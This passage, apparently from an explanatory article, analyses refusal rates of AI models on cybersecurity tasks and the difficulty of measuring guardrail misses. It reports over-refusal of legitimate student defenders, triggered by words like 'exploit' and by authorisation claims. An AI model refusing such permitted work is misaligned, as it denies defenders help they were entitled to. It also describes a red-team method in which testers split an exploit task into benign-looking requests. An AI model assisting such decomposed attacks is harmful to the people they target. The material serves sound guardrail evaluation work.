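| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| All interactions | 12.2% |

The overall refusal rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. At least a third of the interactions must have concerned tasks with refusal rates below 12.2%, or the average would have been higher. A team working only on hardening its systems would have been refused far more often than the average suggests.

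Campbell found that refusals were 2.72 times as likely when a request contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass". Log analysis involves little of this vocabulary, which fits the pattern. But requests with those words may also have asked for riskier things, so the comparison can't show that the words themselves caused the refusals. A better test would send two versions of each request that differ only in those words.

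The study ran a similar test on statements of authorisation. Students often wrote that they were on the defending team or taking part in a sanctioned exercise. When the researchers removed such statements from refused requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell suggests that models treat a claim of permission as a sign that the task is dangerous. The post doesn't explain why the starting rate was 21.8% for requests that models had already refused. If the researchers got that figure by resending the original requests, most weren't refused the second time, and some of the drop could be chance.

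The main advantage of this dataset is that its labels come from the setting. Everyone asking was a legitimate defender, so no judge had to guess at anyone's intentions. But the models saw only the text, and an attacker could send the same request with the same claim to be a defender. A refusal can therefore be wrong for the student and still follow from a reasonable policy.

Requests for help with hardening, malware analysis and incident response would mostly be benign under Anthropic's categories too, so refusing them looks like a mistake by either standard. Refusing to write an exploit would be a mistake by Campbell's standard but correct by Anthropic's.

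The data contain no high-stakes requests, so they can't show what the refusals prevented. The study also counts refusals by whole systems, without separating a guardrail's blocks from the model's own refusals, and it appeared three months before Fable 5.

Campbell recommends that authorisation come from the system instead of from a claim in the prompt. Anthropic has moved in this direction with verification programmes, which give approved security and life-science professionals less restrictive safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many biology and cybersecurity queries to its later model still go to weaker models, and affected teams can apply to these programmes. Fallback rates are therefore harder to compare over time, because the rate for ordinary users will fall as professionals move to the programmes, even if the classifier stays the same.

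### Why misses are hard to count

Users notice false refusals and complain about them, and the company can read the requests its guardrail flagged. But someone who gets dangerous help from a chatbot has good reason not to report it. Medical researchers have a similar problem when doctors do follow-up examinations only on patients who test positive. They learn how many positives were false but not how many ill patients the test missed.

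The text of an allowed request may not be enough to tell whether the guardrail should have blocked it, because it need not state who is doing the work or with what authorisation. Anthropic says these two facts distinguish legitimate from harmful use in high-risk dual-use work.

A harmful task can also be split across several requests. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions led to a working exploit, and in all four a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic's policy allowed each request to Fable 5.1, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would have found no misses. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1, but the method might matter more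 with a more capable model.

A second detector can help estimate how many high-stakes requests a guardrail misses. In the example traffic, a million requests include 100 high-stakes ones, and the guardrail catches 95. Suppose the second detector finds 80 high-stakes requests, which people then confirm, and the guardrail had caught 76 of them. The guardrail's estimated intercept rate is 76/80, or 95%, which matches its true rate.

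This estimate is reliable only if the two detectors fail independently. If the traffic also contained 20 well-disguised requests that both detectors missed, the guardrail's true intercept rate would be 95 out of 120, or 79%, but the estimate would still be 95%. Planting known attacks in live traffic has a similar limit, because it measures the intercept rate only for attacks the testers thought of.

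### What an audit of allowed traffic would cost

The most direct method is to read a random sample of the requests that the guardrail allowed. It doesn't depend on a second detector, but it takes a lot of reading when high-stakes requests are rare. In the example traffic, about one allowed request in 196,000 is high-stakes. Reviewers would have to read about 587,000 allowed requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At two minutes each, that is about ten years of full-time work for one person.

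Finding one miss doesn't give a useful rate. Estimating the number of misses with a margin of error of about 50% would require finding roughly 15, which means reading about three million requests.

A smaller audit can make a guardrail look better than it is. If reviewers read 10,000 allowed requests and find nothing dangerous, the true share of dangerous requests among those allowed could still be about 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. In the example traffic, that would be as many as 294 misses alongside the 95 interceptions, so the guardrail could be catching only about a quarter of high-stakes requests.

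A language model can do most of the reading. If it wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, it will send human reviewers about 980 harmless requests from the example traffic, along with any guardrail misses it detects. The reviewers could read those in about 33 hours. But the number of misses they find is a minimum, because the model may fail to flag the same disguised requests that the guardrail missed.

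Reviewers can also concentrate on requests that scored just below the guardrail's threshold. Suppose the 10,000 allowed requests with the highest scores contain four of the five misses. Reading all of them would take about 330 hours and find those four. The fifth might be a successful jailbreak with a very low score, among 970,000 harmless requests. If the reviewers also read one in a hundred of the remaining requests, each miss they found there would have to count as 100. Over many audits their estimates would average five, the true number, but any single audit would give either 4 or 104.

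An audit also requires stored conversations. For Fable 5 and models with similar or higher capabilities, Anthropic adopted a rule to keep all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. With Fable 5.1, it let eligible business customers use the model without retention while Anthropic finishes a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. By default, the customer will do any human review in that system. This protects business secrets, but Anthropic would need those customers' cooperation to audit a random sample of all allowed traffic.
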